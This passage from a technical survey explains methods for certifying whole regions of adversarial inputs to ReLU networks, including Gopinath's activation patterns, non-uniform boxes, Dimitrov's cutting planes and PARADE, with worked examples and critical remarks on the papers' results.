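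Gopinath and colleagues proved that the region is convex if the pattern also fixes every neuron that feeds into a fixed neuron, directly or through other layers. The layer-by-layer formula above then still applies to the fixed neurons, each of which adds one linear inequality. A pattern can therefore fix all of the first few layers and part of the next, and leave the later layers free.

Their algorithm starts from one input with the desired output and records its full activation pattern. It then uses Reluplex, an exact solver for ReLU networks, to check whether the pattern alone guarantees the output. If it doesn't, the algorithm returns the pattern together with the inequalities for the output. If it does, the algorithm drops whole layers from the pattern, starting with the last, and runs the solver after each one. When the guarantee fails, it restores the layer it has just dropped and tries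 dropping that layer's neurons one at a time, keeping each change that preserves the guarantee.

With n layers and at most m neurons per layer, this takes at most n + m solver calls. Freeing any single neuron in the final pattern would lose the guarantee or convexity. A different pattern might fix fewer neurons, but finding the one that fixes the fewest could require checking exponentially many patterns.

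In the running example, the algorithm cannot free the only neuron, because that would leave the whole unit square, which includes the non-adversarial point (1, 1). The "neuron off" region therefore keeps its area of 0.5. Starting from an input where the neuron is on, the algorithm returns the strip between x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 1.5.

On an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, a pattern that fixed the first layer and one neuron of the second covered 3,904 images of the digit 6. A pattern for the digit 9 that fixed all 100 neurons covered a single image. But fixing few neurons does not guarantee a large region. For the digit 2, a pattern that fixed the first layer and one neuron of the second covered only four images.

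Gopinath and colleagues also analysed a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with six layers of 50 neurons. They took the patterns from recorded inputs instead of using the solver to free neurons. Reluplex proved 3,600 patterns for the advice "clear of conflict", at about one minute each. Together these covered 5,532 recorded inputs, an average of about 1.5 per pattern. One pattern that fixed neurons only in the fifth layer covered 109,417 inputs before they strengthened it enough to prove. Such a pattern describes a union of polytopes rather than a single convex region. Methods from 2023 onwards build similar unions to approximate a preimage.

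To make the polytopes readable, Gopinath and colleagues fitted a box inside each one, using the LP that maximises the sum of the widths. The LP also keeps each range within the values found among the recorded inputs with that pattern. If those inputs all share the same value for an angle or a speed, the box has zero width in that dimension. In one published box, the distance to the other aircraft runs from 31,900 to 37,976, but that aircraft's heading and speed are fixed.

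The boxes also helped with longer proofs. Reluplex could not prove one safety property of the drone network within its 12-hour limit. Gopinath and colleagues first proved the property on the polytopes of known patterns, which took an hour. They then removed the boxes inside these polytopes from the input region and checked the remaining pieces in parallel. The slowest check took 2 hours and 10 minutes. Boxes are convenient for this step because removing a small box from a larger one leaves pieces that can be divided into boxes.

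The method also works for misclassified inputs. Gopinath and colleagues started with an image of a 1 that the MNIST network classified as a 2, and derived a pattern and a box of other images that the network misclassifies in the same way. They did not limit the box to a perturbation budget, so the certified errors can include images that differ from the original by more than a small attack would allow.

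### A box with a separate width for each input

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, enlarged the box directly. They let each input j vary by its own amount ε_j on either side of its original value, and looked for the amounts that maximise Σ_j log ε_j, and therefore the box's volume, while a verifier can still certify the box. Their regions surrounded correctly classified images, but the same calculation applies to a wrong target class.

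The gain from using separate widths can be calculated for a single flat boundary. Suppose the margin falls by |a_j| for each unit that input j moves in its worst direction, and reaches zero after falling by s. A box with equal widths can then have a width of at most ε = s/Σ_j |a_j|. If the widths can differ, their product is largest when each of the n inputs uses an equal share of the margin, so ε_j = s/(n·|a_j|). This increases the geometric mean of the widths by a factor equal to the arithmetic mean of the |a_j| divided by their geometric mean.

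This factor is 1 when all the coefficients are equal, so separate widths gain nothing in the running example. It is large when the network is much more sensitive to some inputs than to others. For the boundary x1 + 0.1·x2 = 0.6 and a box centred on (0.3, 0.5), equal widths give a square with an area of 0.21. Separate widths let x2 cover its full range from 0 to 1 while x1 runs from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives an area of 0.4.

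In a deep network the verifier's bounds depend on the widths in a complicated way, so the method uses the bounds' gradient to adjust the widths. It encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines, λz and λz + μ, because their coefficients have simple, differentiable formulas. The widths are then optimised with an augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique that penalises constraint violations more and more heavily. The result may still violate a constraint slightly, so the last step repeatedly multiplies all widths by 0.99 until the verifier certifies the box.

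Liu, Tomioka and Cevher compared the best box that has equal widths with the best box that has separate widths, using the same bounds for both. The table gives the geometric mean of the ε_j, averaged over test images, for some of their networks. Pixel values run from −1 to 1. "Adversarial" means training on attacked images. SVHN is a collection of colour photographs of house numbers.

| Images and hidden layers | Training | Equal widths | Separate widths | Ratio |
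|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | ordinary | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| MNIST, 3 × 100 | adversarial | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN, 3 × 1,024 | ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN, 3 × 1,024 | adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The ratios are per input dimension, so even a small ratio means a large difference in volume. For an MNIST image with a ratio of 1.18, the box with separate widths has about 10^57 times the volume of the box with equal widths. The gains are larger after adversarial training. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher conclude that the decision boundaries of such networks run almost parallel to some of the axes, so the box can grow in those directions without shrinking much in the others.

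The optimal boxes also had similar proportions across images. In an MNIST network with ordinary training, the width vectors of two images had an average cosine similarity of 0.977. Identical proportions would give 1, and random widths would give about 0.75. The widths found for one image could therefore be a good starting point for the next.

These boxes are probably smaller than they could be, because the certificate bounds two scores separately and then subtracts the bounds, instead of bounding their difference directly. The PARADE paper later compared its regions with boxes from this method.

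In a box, the limits on one pixel cannot depend on the value of another, even when each pixel has its own width. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher suggested future work on "oblique bounds", in which the optimiser would also choose an orthogonal matrix that rotates the box. For an MNIST image, this matrix would be 784 by 784, while the box has 784 widths.

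## 2020: polyhedra cut out with planes learned from samples

Methods based on activation patterns start from a small certified polytope and try to enlarge it. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Inference of Symbolic Adversarial Examples*, instead started from a box too large to certify and cut pieces off it until the proof succeeded. They found each cutting plane by fitting a simple classifier to sampled inputs. This was the first version of the PARADE work, and its main product was the polyhedron. A later version certified a box first.

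### From a box of attacks to a polyhedron

The algorithm takes an image, a wrong target class, a budget ε and an attack that finds different adversarial examples from different random starts. For their image experiments, Dimitrov and colleagues collected 10,000 examples from two attacks. The first candidate region is the smallest box that contains all the examples, so each pixel ranges from its lowest to its highest value in these examples. Later steps only remove parts of this box.

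If the verifier can't certify the candidate, the algorithm adds one slanted face per iteration:

1. It looks for the worst counterexample x* in the candidate, the point where the margin is lowest.
2. It finds the point of the candidate farthest from x* and places equally spaced points on the line between the two. Around each of these it draws random samples from a normal distribution, and keeps the samples that are counterexamples and lie in the candidate. A binary search makes the distribution as wide as possible while enough of the samples are still counterexamples.
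3. It separates these counterexamples from the attacks still in the candidate by logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a plane between two classes of points.
4. It cuts the candidate along this plane and runs the verifier again.

A real counterexample is an input that the network does not classify as the target class. An abstract counterexample is one where the linear relaxation allows a negative margin, even if the network's own margin is positive. Removing the real ones may not be enough for a proof, because the verifier can still fail on the abstract ones, but removing abstract ones can discard adversarial inputs. At regular intervals, the algorithm tries a cut of each kind and continues with the kind that raises the verifier's bound on the margin more per second of computing time.

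In the running example, suppose the attacks include (0, 0), (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1), so the first candidate is the whole unit square. The worst counterexample is (1, 1), and the farthest point from it is (0, 0). On the line between them, the real counterexamples lie beyond (0.75, 0.75). The verifier's bound, 0.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2), is negative beyond (0.5, 0.5), so the abstract counterexamples fill half the square. If the first plane cuts the square at x1 + x2 = 1.6, the relaxation tightens and the bound becomes 0.5 − 0.375(x1 + x2), which leaves abstract counterexamples only where x1 + x2 is above 4/3. A second cut at x1 + x2 = 1.4 gives the polyhedron with an area of 0.82 that the verifier can certify.

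Abstract counterexamples and attacks can overlap, so often no plane separates them perfectly. Dimitrov and colleagues gave each counterexample 100 times the weight of an attack, which makes the plane more likely to remove too much than too little. With high-dimensional inputs, later cuts sometimes improved the bound very little. They suspected that the samples were too alike, so they kept the counterexamples from the last few iterations to add variety.

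Checking exactly whether a sample is an abstract counterexample requires solving an LP, which is too slow for thousands of samples. With the triangle relaxation, the algorithm instead reuses the LP solution for x*. Working through the network, it places each undecided neuron's output for the sample at the same fraction of the way from its lower to its upper bound as in that solution. The resulting values satisfy the relaxation, so a negative margin proves that the sample is an abstract counterexample. A positive margin is inconclusive, because other allowed values might give a negative one. With DeepPoly, the check is even faster because the algorithm back-substitutes to the inputs only once and then inserts each sample into the resulting formula.

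The verifier can also reuse work between iterations. Each candidate lies inside the previous one, so a decided neuron stays decided and only the undecided neurons need new bounds. Dimitrov and colleagues report that the undecided neurons are usually a small subset, so the verifier can skip most of the LPs.

If 30 or 50 cuts (depending on the network) are not enough, the algorithm shrinks the candidate towards a centre. The centre's value in each pixel is the median over the attacks still in the candidate. Every face moves the same fraction θ of the way to the centre without turning, so the result is a scaled copy of the candidate. Even a little shrinking removes a lot of volume in high dimensions. With 784 pixels, θ = 0.1 multiplies the volume by 0.9^784, or about 10^−36.

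The centre itself may be non-adversarial. Suppose a point with three coordinates is adversarial only if their sum is below 2.5, and attacks are found at (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The median in each coordinate is 1, so the centre is (1, 1, 1), which is not adversarial. Shrinking a region towards such a centre cannot produce a certified region.

### How much a tilted plane removes

Dimitrov and colleagues also analysed how much of the adversarial region this kind of cutting can preserve. In their simplified setting, the inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions, and the adversarial region is a box in which every coordinate ranges from 0 to σ. The algorithm adds m planes, each of which should match one of the box's faces but may tilt away from it by up to an angle α. It learns each plane's position from samples drawn uniformly from the cube.

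Consider a plane that should match the face x1 = σ. Its normal vector, scaled to length 1, has a component of cos α along x1. In the worst case, the other d − 1 components all equal sin α/√(d−1). Moving each of the other inputs across the full width of the box then changes the weighted sum by σ·√(d−1)·sin α. To stay on the plane, x1 has to change by this amount divided by cos α. So even if the plane touches the correct face at one corner, it can cut into the box elsewhere to a depth of

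δ = σ·√(d−1)·tan α.

The loss grows with the number of inputs. For 784 inputs, a tilt of about 2 degrees makes δ equal to the whole width of the box. However, δ is the depth at the worst corner. If δ is at most σ, a plane that touches the face at the opposite corner removes a wedge with an average depth of δ/2, so the real loss is half the loss used in the formula.

The plane can also be in the wrong position. It has to keep every adversarial sample, so one sample close to the correct face prevents it from cutting much deeper. A uniform sample from the cube falls in the adversarial layer of thickness e next to that face with probability σ^(d−1)·e, and the expected number of draws is the inverse of this probability. If each plane has to keep a share v of the box's width, e can be at most σ(1 − δ/σ − v). In the worst case, m such planes together keep a share v^m of the volume. To keep a share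 V in total, the algorithm therefore needs v = V^(1/m), and the expected number of samples per plane is at most

1 / (σ^d · (1 − δ/σ − V^(1/m))).

For d = m = 100, σ = 0.8 and planes without tilt, keeping 90% of the volume takes about 4.7 × 10^12 samples, and keeping 95% takes about twice as many.

The formula also limits how much volume the algorithm is guaranteed to keep. The number of samples becomes infinite as V^(1/m) approaches 1 − δ/σ, so even unlimited samples only guarantee a share of

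(1 − √(d−1)·tan α)^m.

For d = m = 10 and a tilt of 4 degrees, this is (1 − 3 × 0.0699)^10, or about 0.095. The paper gives 0.9 for this case. Its second example, with d = m = 100 and a tilt of 0.12 degrees, has the same problem, because the formula guarantees only about 0.12 of the volume. To guarantee 0.9, the tilt must stay below about 0.2 degrees in the first case and 0.006 degrees in the second. The paper's angles are close to those that keep 0.1 of the volume (3.9 and 0.13 degrees), so the share kept may have been confused with the share lost. If so, the correction strengthens the paper's point that small errors in slope greatly reduce the guaranteed volume.

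### What the hardness result covers

Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that generating the best polyhedron greedily takes time exponential in the number of inputs. However, the formula gives only an upper limit on the number of samples needed, so it cannot show that an algorithm needs that many. Even if the limit were exact, it would apply only to algorithms that place planes one by one using uniform samples. The hardness of computing a polytope's volume, by contrast, does not depend on the choice of algorithm.

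A binary search solves the simplified problem quickly. It starts from one adversarial point and varies a single input to find the value above which the point stops being adversarial. Because the region is a box, this limit is σ whatever the point's other inputs are. With d = 100 and σ = 0.8, eleven tests per input, or 1,100 in total, find every limit accurately enough to keep more than 90% of the volume, compared with 4.7 × 10^12 samples for each plane. The search relies on knowing that the region is a box, so it would not work on a real network, but it shows that the simplified problem is not hard in itself. The problem also gives a polyhedron no advantage, since the best region is a box and any tilt in a plane is an error.

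Nearly all of the 4.7 × 10^12 comes from the factor σ^d. Only about one in 4.9 billion random points of the cube is adversarial, so the algorithm needs most of its samples just to find adversarial points. If σ were close to 1, about 950 samples per plane would be enough.

The practical algorithm has the opposite problem, because its first box already consists mostly of adversarial inputs. For one MNIST image, on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, Dimitrov and colleagues drew 100,000 uniform samples from the first box and found no counterexample, which implies with 95% confidence that real counterexamples fill less than 0.003% of the box. Sampling along the line from the worst counterexample found 4,601 counterexamples, and the algorithm reached a certified region after five cuts.

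### Mortgage applications with two free inputs

The closest earlier method was Polaris, which *Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh, 2018) introduced to explain rejections. For a rejected mortgage application, Polaris looks for a region of similar applications that the network would approve. It first uses a gradient search to find a nearby approved application. It then takes the part of that application's activation-pattern polytope where the network approves, and adds neighbouring polytopes if the shared face contains approved applications. Finally, it places a small box or simplex in the union of these pieces and enlarges it with small random moves while it still fits.

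Dimitrov and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 applications, using the mortgage network that Zhang and colleagues had trained. The network has 21 input features and five layers of 200 neurons. Only the interest rate and the ratio of the loan to the property's value could vary, so the areas of the regions could be calculated exactly.

| Method | Average time | Median area |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 329 s | 7.9 |
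| Cutting planes, DeepPoly | 105 s | 7.3 |
| Cutting planes, triangle relaxation | 396 s | 16.5 |

The triangle relaxation gave regions with 2.3 times the area of DeepPoly's, but took 3.8 times as long. This is the paper's only comparison of the two relaxations, because all the main image experiments used DeepPoly. With two inputs, a ratio of 2.3 is about 1.5 per input, but these results don't show whether a similar ratio would hold for hundreds of pixels.

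The comparison with Polaris is less direct than it appears in the table, because the cutting method depended on Polaris's output. Dimitrov and colleagues had no set of attacks from which to build the first box, so they used a box around all the polytopes that Polaris had found, enlarged by 5% in each direction. The running times also depend partly on how the programs were written. Zhang and colleagues report that Polaris spends most of its time setting up LPs and less than 2% solving them.

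### Images with hundreds or thousands of free inputs

For the image experiments, Dimitrov and colleagues used the first 100 test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, leaving out those that the network misclassified. They tried to build one region for each pair of an image and a wrong class that the attacks could reach. None of the networks had adversarial training, which would have made the attacks harder.

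They bounded the number of images in each polyhedron from below with a box inside it and from above with a box around it. They found the inner box with the linear program in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. The table gives median counts. A region counts as a failure if its inner box holds fewer images than the 10,000 that the attacks had already supplied.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Regions attempted | Failures | Images in inner box | Images in box around | Average time |
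|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 1,610 | 0.045 | 51 | 5 | 10^52 | 10^147 | 783 s |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 3,604 | 0.12 | 64 | 0 | 10^258 | 10^441 | 399 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48,064 | 0.05 | 12 | 5 | 10^79 | 10^115 | 4,310 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 4,852 | 0.01 | 43 | 11 | 10^265 | 10^458 | 297 s |

The method succeeded on 149 of the 170 regions. It was slowest on the largest network, where it took about 72 minutes per region and failed on 5 of the 12 regions. On the two smaller convolutional networks, it took less than seven minutes per region on average.

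The paper's headline counts of 10^258 and 10^265 are the numbers of images in the inner boxes. The polyhedra contain at least that many, but the results do not show how many more. On ConvSmall for MNIST, the two medians differ by a factor of 10^183. Dimitrov and colleagues also didn't test a method that certifies only a box, so these experiments don't measure what the slanted faces add.

To compare on images, they wrote their own version of Polaris that could handle convolutional layers and ran it on ConvSmall for MNIST. They collected up to 100 polytopes for each of the first 25 images with a successful attack. Fitting a single convex shape into the union was too slow with so many inputs, so they added up the inner boxes of the separate polytopes instead. The total was 100 images, or about one per polytope. This is again only a lower bound, but it is so far below 10^258 that joining 100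 neighbouring polytopes looks hopeless as a way to build a large region in this network.

In another test, Dimitrov and colleagues switched off the final shrinking step to see how many cuts a proof takes. They used the same MNIST image, target class and budget (ε = 0.05) for three fully connected networks.

| Network | Cuts | Time | Images in first box | Images in box around the result | Images in inner box |
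|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 1 | 88 s | 10^285 | 10^285 | 10^285 |
| 2 × 100 | 63 | 2,409 s | 10^232 | 10^232 | 10^108 |
| 5 × 100 | 71 | 6,280 s | 10^334 | 10^334 | 10^88 |

In all three cases, the box around the result is as large as the first box, to the nearest power of ten, even after 71 cuts. A slanted plane can cut off a corner while every pixel keeps its full range, as in the example of half of the cube. The inner box shrinks much more, by a factor of 10^246 in the deepest network.

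The first box limits the result, because the algorithm cannot recover adversarial images outside the range that the attacks covered. The largest box contains 10^334 images, which corresponds to about 2.7 brightness levels per pixel, whereas the budget allows at least 13. The attacks evidently resembled one another closely.

Dimitrov and colleagues suggest that larger networks need more cuts because they divide the input space into smaller linear pieces. They also suggest that the deepest network's inner box is so small because depth makes the decision boundary more complicated. The test is little evidence for either explanation, because it used only one image and the first boxes differed in size by a factor of up to 10^102.

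## 2022: a certified box first, then a polyhedron around it

The 2020 cutting-plane method had no safeguard against losing volume, so a badly placed plane or the final shrinking step could leave a region far smaller than necessary. In 2022, Dimitrov and colleagues presented a new version, PARADE (short for "provably robust adversarial examples"), at the ICLR conference. PARADE takes its planes from the verifier's linear bounds, so it needs no sampled counterexamples. It also certifies a box before it looks for a polyhedron, and no later plane may cut into that box.

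The method uses three regions. The outer box O surrounds the sampled attacks and may contain inputs that are not adversarial. The certified box U lies inside O, and the certified polyhedron P contains U and also lies inside O. Dimitrov describes P as optional, since U is already a complete result.

### Shrinking the outer box

For changes in pixel brightness, Dimitrov and colleagues collect 2,500 attacks from each of two gradient-based algorithms, Frank-Wolfe and projected gradient descent (PGD). O is the smallest box that contains them all, as in the 2020 version. Every attack stays within the budget for every pixel, so every image in O does too, and so do all images in U and P.

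One way to find U is to adjust the limits of a box by gradient descent, as Liu, Tomioka and Cevher did in 2019. Dimitrov and colleagues object that small changes in the limits can change the verifier's bound a lot, which forces the optimiser to take small steps, and that every step needs a full run of the verifier. They also found that bad starting points led to small regions. PARADE instead runs the verifier, keeps the resulting linear bound fixed while it chooses new limits, and then runs the verifier again, so it never needs the verifier's gradient.

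Each iteration starts with a box whose limits are l_j and u_j. For the rival class with the lowest bound, the verifier returns a linear lower bound on the margin, L(x) = a·x + b, and its minimum e on the box. If e is zero or more, PARADE returns the box. Otherwise it sets p = −c·e, where c is a constant between 0 and 1, and solves a linear program for the new limits l′_j and u′_j:

maximise Σ_j (u′_j − l′_j)

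subject to Σ_j [ max(0, a_j)·l′_j + min(0, a_j)·u′_j ] + b ≥ −p

and l_j ≤ l′_j ≤ u′_j ≤ u_j for every j.

The left side of the constraint is the closed form for the minimum of L on the new box. It is linear in the new limits, so a linear program is enough.

The constant c sets how much each iteration removes. With c = 0, L must be non-negative everywhere on the new box. That is usually too strict, because the verifier computed L on the larger box, where the relaxation was looser. With c close to 1, each iteration removes very little, and the verifier can compute a tighter bound before the next cut. The final region is usually larger, but reaching it takes more iterations.

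In the running example, O is the unit square and the bound is 0.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2), with a minimum of −0.5. With c = 0.4, the bound may fall to −0.2 on the new box, so the upper limits of the two inputs can add up to at most 1.4. Many boxes with the same total width satisfy this. In the square one, both inputs range from 0 to 0.7, and the area is 0.49. On this box, z is at most 0.4 and the verifier proves a margin of at least 0.1, so the box can serve as U.

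With c = 0, the upper limits could add up to at most 1, so the area could be at most 0.25. With c = 0.65, three rounds of shrinking give a sum of about 1.4995 and an area of 0.562, just below the maximum of 0.5625.

### Which pixels lose their range

The LP first cuts the pixels that affect the bound most, which are those with the largest |a_j|. Pixels with equal |a_j| can share a cut in any proportion, as in the running example, but there is a solution in which at most one pixel loses only part of its range. In that solution, every other pixel either keeps its full range or is fixed at the end where L is higher.

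For example, suppose each of 784 pixels has a range of width 0.1, or about 26 brightness levels. Twenty of them have |a_j| = 2, the others have |a_j| = 0.1, and the minimum has to rise by 1. Fixing one of the 20 raises the minimum by 0.2, so one solution of the LP fixes five of them and leaves the other 779 pixels' ranges unchanged. This reduces the number of images in the box by a factor of 26^5, or about 12 million.

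Dimitrov and colleagues use uniform shrinking as their baseline, which moves every lower and upper limit inwards by the same amount. In this example, each limit would have to move by about 0.0086. Each pixel's range would lose 17% of its width, and the number of images in the box would fall by a factor of roughly 10^64. Half of this movement would not change the minimum, because only one end of each range affects it.

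Still, total width is an imperfect substitute for the number of images. Removing one level from a pixel always reduces the total width by the same amount, but it reduces the number of images by a much larger factor when the pixel has few levels left. Spreading the same total cut evenly over the 20 influential pixels would leave each with three quarters of its range and reduce the number of images by a factor of only about 300.

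Dimitrov and colleagues say that maximising the volume of the new box is hard because the problem is not convex. But for a single step with a fixed linear bound, one can instead maximise the logarithm of the volume, which is concave and has its maximum at the same box (if that box has positive volume). Each pixel's new width is then the smaller of its old width and τ/|a_j|, where τ is one number for all pixels, chosen so that the constraint just holds. In the example, this rule gives the even spread over the 20 pixels. The box stage might therefore produce larger boxes with a different objective, although a better single step doesn't guarantee a better final box.

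### What the two theorems guarantee

The soundness theorem states that if the box stage converges, its result is a certified region. This follows because the algorithm returns a box only after the verifier has certified it. The theorem does not guarantee a large box, or any box at all, since the algorithm reports a failure if it reaches its maximum number of iterations.

The convergence theorem assumes that running the verifier again on a smaller region never gives a worse result than reusing the old bound. Dimitrov and colleagues call this property objective-monotonicity. More precisely, suppose a region X lies inside a larger region Y, and the verifier computes a linear bound for each. The minimum over X of the bound for X must be at least as high as the minimum over X of the bound for Y.

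With this assumption, write e_i for the minimum after i rounds of shrinking. The new bound on the new box is at least as good as the old bound there, and the LP has kept the old bound at or above c·e_(i−1). So

e_i ≥ c·e_(i−1), and therefore e_i ≥ c^i·e_0.

Both sides are negative until the proof succeeds, so the shortfall shrinks exponentially. For pixel changes, Dimitrov and colleagues start with c = 0.99 and multiply it by 0.99 in every iteration, so later cuts are larger. By the same argument, a constant c of 0.99 would need 69 iterations to guarantee that the shortfall has halved and 688 to guarantee that it has fallen to a thousandth of its original size. The falling c reduces these numbers to 12 and 37.

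A shortfall that shrinks exponentially may never reach zero. In the running example, it never does if the constant c is 2/3 or more. PARADE therefore sets p to zero once p falls below a threshold, which requires the old bound to be non-negative on the next box.

DeepPoly does not satisfy the assumption. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) shows this type of failure with a single ReLU, r = max(0, z), using CROWN, which chooses its lower line by the same rule as DeepPoly. If z ranges from −3 to 2, the rule selects r ≥ 0, so the lower bound is 0. If z ranges only from −1 to 2, the rule selects r ≥ z, and the lower bound falls to −1. For a margin of r + 0.5, the verifier would certify the interval from −3 to 2 but fail on the smaller interval from −1 to 2.

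Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that DeepPoly and most other practical verifiers violate the assumption, but report that it holds in most cases. Boetius and colleagues also prove a weaker property for fully connected ReLU networks: as all sides of a box shrink to zero, the gap between CROWN's lower and upper bounds on the output also shrinks to zero. CROWN can therefore certify any sufficiently small box around an input with a positive margin. But PARADE does not shrink all sides together, so this result does not prove that the box stage succeeds.

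The assumption can also fail for a verifier that computes every margin exactly, because the rival class with the lowest bound can change. Suppose two margins on the unit square are 0.5 − x1 and 0.6 − x2. Their minima are −0.5 and −0.4, so PARADE works on the first. With c = 0.5 it limits x1 to 0.75, which raises that minimum to −0.25. The other minimum is still −0.4, so the shortfall is 0.4 instead of the 0.25 in the theorem. The next iteration works on the other margin, so the algorithm is slowed but still makes progress. Including every rival's bound in the LP would avoid this delay.

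On two of the MNIST networks, the first box gave bounds below −1,000, which were too poor for the box stage to converge. Dimitrov and colleagues shrank the box uniformly until the bound was above −100, then used the smaller box in place of O.

### Planes that leave the certified box intact

The polyhedron stage starts again from O and cuts inwards, instead of growing outwards from U. Each pass works as follows:

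1. The verifier computes bounds on the current polyhedron. If every margin is provably positive, PARADE returns the polyhedron.
2. For each rival class whose bound L(x) is not positive everywhere, PARADE takes the margin plane L(x) ≥ 0.
3. For each undecided neuron, it takes two ReLU planes, described below.
4. It shifts each plane outwards, if necessary, until the plane removes nothing from U, and then adds all the planes to the polyhedron.

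Without the shift, the margin planes would already give a certified region, the polyhedral envelope that Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk used in 2019. But this region may leave out part of U. In the running example, it is the part of the unit square where x1 + x2 is at most 1. Its area is 0.5, about the same as U's, but it excludes the corner of U near (0.7, 0.7), which has an area of 0.08.

The shift in the fourth step is the bias adjustment. For a plane h(x) ≥ 0, PARADE computes h_min, the smallest value of h on U, and replaces the inequality with

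h(x) − min(0, h_min) ≥ 0.

If h_min is zero or more, the plane does not cut into U and stays where it is. Otherwise it moves, without turning, until it just touches U. Because U is a box, h_min can be computed with the closed form instead of an LP.

Every point x of U satisfies the adjusted inequality. If h_min is negative, h(x) ≥ h_min gives h(x) − h_min ≥ 0. If it is not, h(x) is already at least zero. The first polyhedron is O, which contains U, and each pass only adds inequalities that all of U satisfies. By induction, every polyhedron in the sequence contains U. Each also lies inside O, because adding inequalities never enlarges a region. This proves that

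U ⊆ P ⊆ O.

The verifier's check in the first step, not the inclusion, proves that the points between U and P are adversarial.

In the running example, both inputs range from 0 to 0.7 in U, and the margin plane is 0.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2) ≥ 0, or x1 + x2 ≤ 1. The smallest value of the left side on U is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so adding 0.2 gives the adjusted plane 0.7 − 0.5(x1 + x2) ≥ 0, or x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4.

The ReLU planes use the verifier's linear bounds for each neuron, g(x) ≤ z ≤ G(x). The neuron is certainly on where g(x) ≥ 0 and certainly off where G(x) ≤ 0. PARADE adds both inequalities as constraints. Before the adjustment, they conflict almost everywhere because both can hold only where z is exactly zero, but afterward both hold on all of U.

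The example has a single neuron, with g and G both equal to x1 + x2 − 1. The "off" plane, x1 + x2 ≤ 1, has to move by 0.4 to clear the corner of U. It becomes x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4, the same as the adjusted margin plane. The "on" plane, x1 + x2 ≥ 1, moves until it touches the opposite corner at (0, 0), where it removes nothing.

The new polyhedron is the unit square without the corner beyond x1 + x2 = 1.4, with area 0.82. In the next pass, the verifier proves a margin of at least 0.1 on it, as calculated earlier, and PARADE returns the polyhedron as P. P has 1.67 times the area of U and contains 94% of the adversarial region.

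Here the polyhedron P depends only on how far U extends in the direction x1 + x2, so different boxes can lead to the same P. If the LP had returned the box with x1 from 0 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.4, U would have had an area of 0.4 and P would have been the same. P can also restore some range to a pixel that U fixes at a single value. For c = 0, one solution of the LP fixes x2 at 0 and lets x1 range from 0 to 1. This U has no area, but the planes touch it at x1 + x2 = 1, and the certified polyhedron has an area of 0.5.

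### Why the margin planes are not enough

At first, Dimitrov and colleagues added only margin planes. The bounds improved a lot in the first few passes and then hardly at all, because each new plane was nearly the same as the last. The researchers suspect the cuts no longer changed the region enough to change the relaxation. A ten-class network also provides at most nine margin planes per pass, whereas the box stage can move the limits of many pixels at once.

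A network with two neurons shows how this happens. Let the inputs again range from 0 to 1, with

z1 = x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1,  z2 = 0.5·x1 + x2 − 1,  m = 0.5 − r1 − r2.

The margin is positive on an area of 0.944. On the unit square, both neurons range from −1 to 0.5, and the verifier's bound is again 0.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2). With c = 0.6, the box stage can produce a U where both inputs range from 0 to 0.8. Each neuron is at most 0.2 there, and the verifier proves a margin of at least 0.1.

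With margin planes only, the adjusted plane is x1 + x2 ≤ 1.6. Every remaining point is adversarial, with a true margin of at least 0.1. But z1 still reaches 0.3 at (1, 0.6), so the relaxation is looser than on U, and the new bound is about 0.5 − 0.346(x1 + x2). Its minimum is −0.054, so the proof fails. The next margin plane has the same direction, and the bias adjustment moves it to x1 + x2 ≤ 1.6 again, so neither it nor any later plane removes any points.

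The adjusted ReLU planes are x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 1.2 and 0.5·x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2. They limit both neurons to 0.2, the same as on U. The bound becomes 0.5 − 0.25(x1 + x2), with a minimum of 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

| Region | Area | Highest z1 or z2 | True smallest margin | Proven margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer box O | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Certified box U | 0.64 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| O with the margin plane | 0.92 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.054 |
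| O with the margin and ReLU planes | 0.88 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Like any other cut, the ReLU planes can only remove volume from the polyhedron. Here they reduce its area from 0.92 to 0.88, and all the inputs they remove are adversarial. They help because they tighten the relaxation, which lets the verifier certify the region of area 0.88 when it could not certify the one of area 0.92. The alternative to P in this example is U, which has an area of 0.64.

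The planes may leave some neurons undecided. Dimitrov describes them as constraints that make the neurons decided, which is true before the bias adjustment. But a neuron that is on at some points of U and off at others must remain undecided on any region that contains U, so only a neuron that keeps one sign on U can become decided on P. In the example, both neurons stay undecided, and only their ranges narrow, from between −1 and 0.5 to between −1 and 0.2.

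Narrower ranges are still useful. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that the tightness of a linear relaxation can depend on the range of a neuron's input. In the two-neuron example, the largest gap between each ReLU and its upper line falls from 0.33 on O to 0.23 after the margin plane and 0.17 after the ReLU planes. In a deep network, later layers also benefit. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* points out that a neuron's bounds determine the relaxation in the layers after it.

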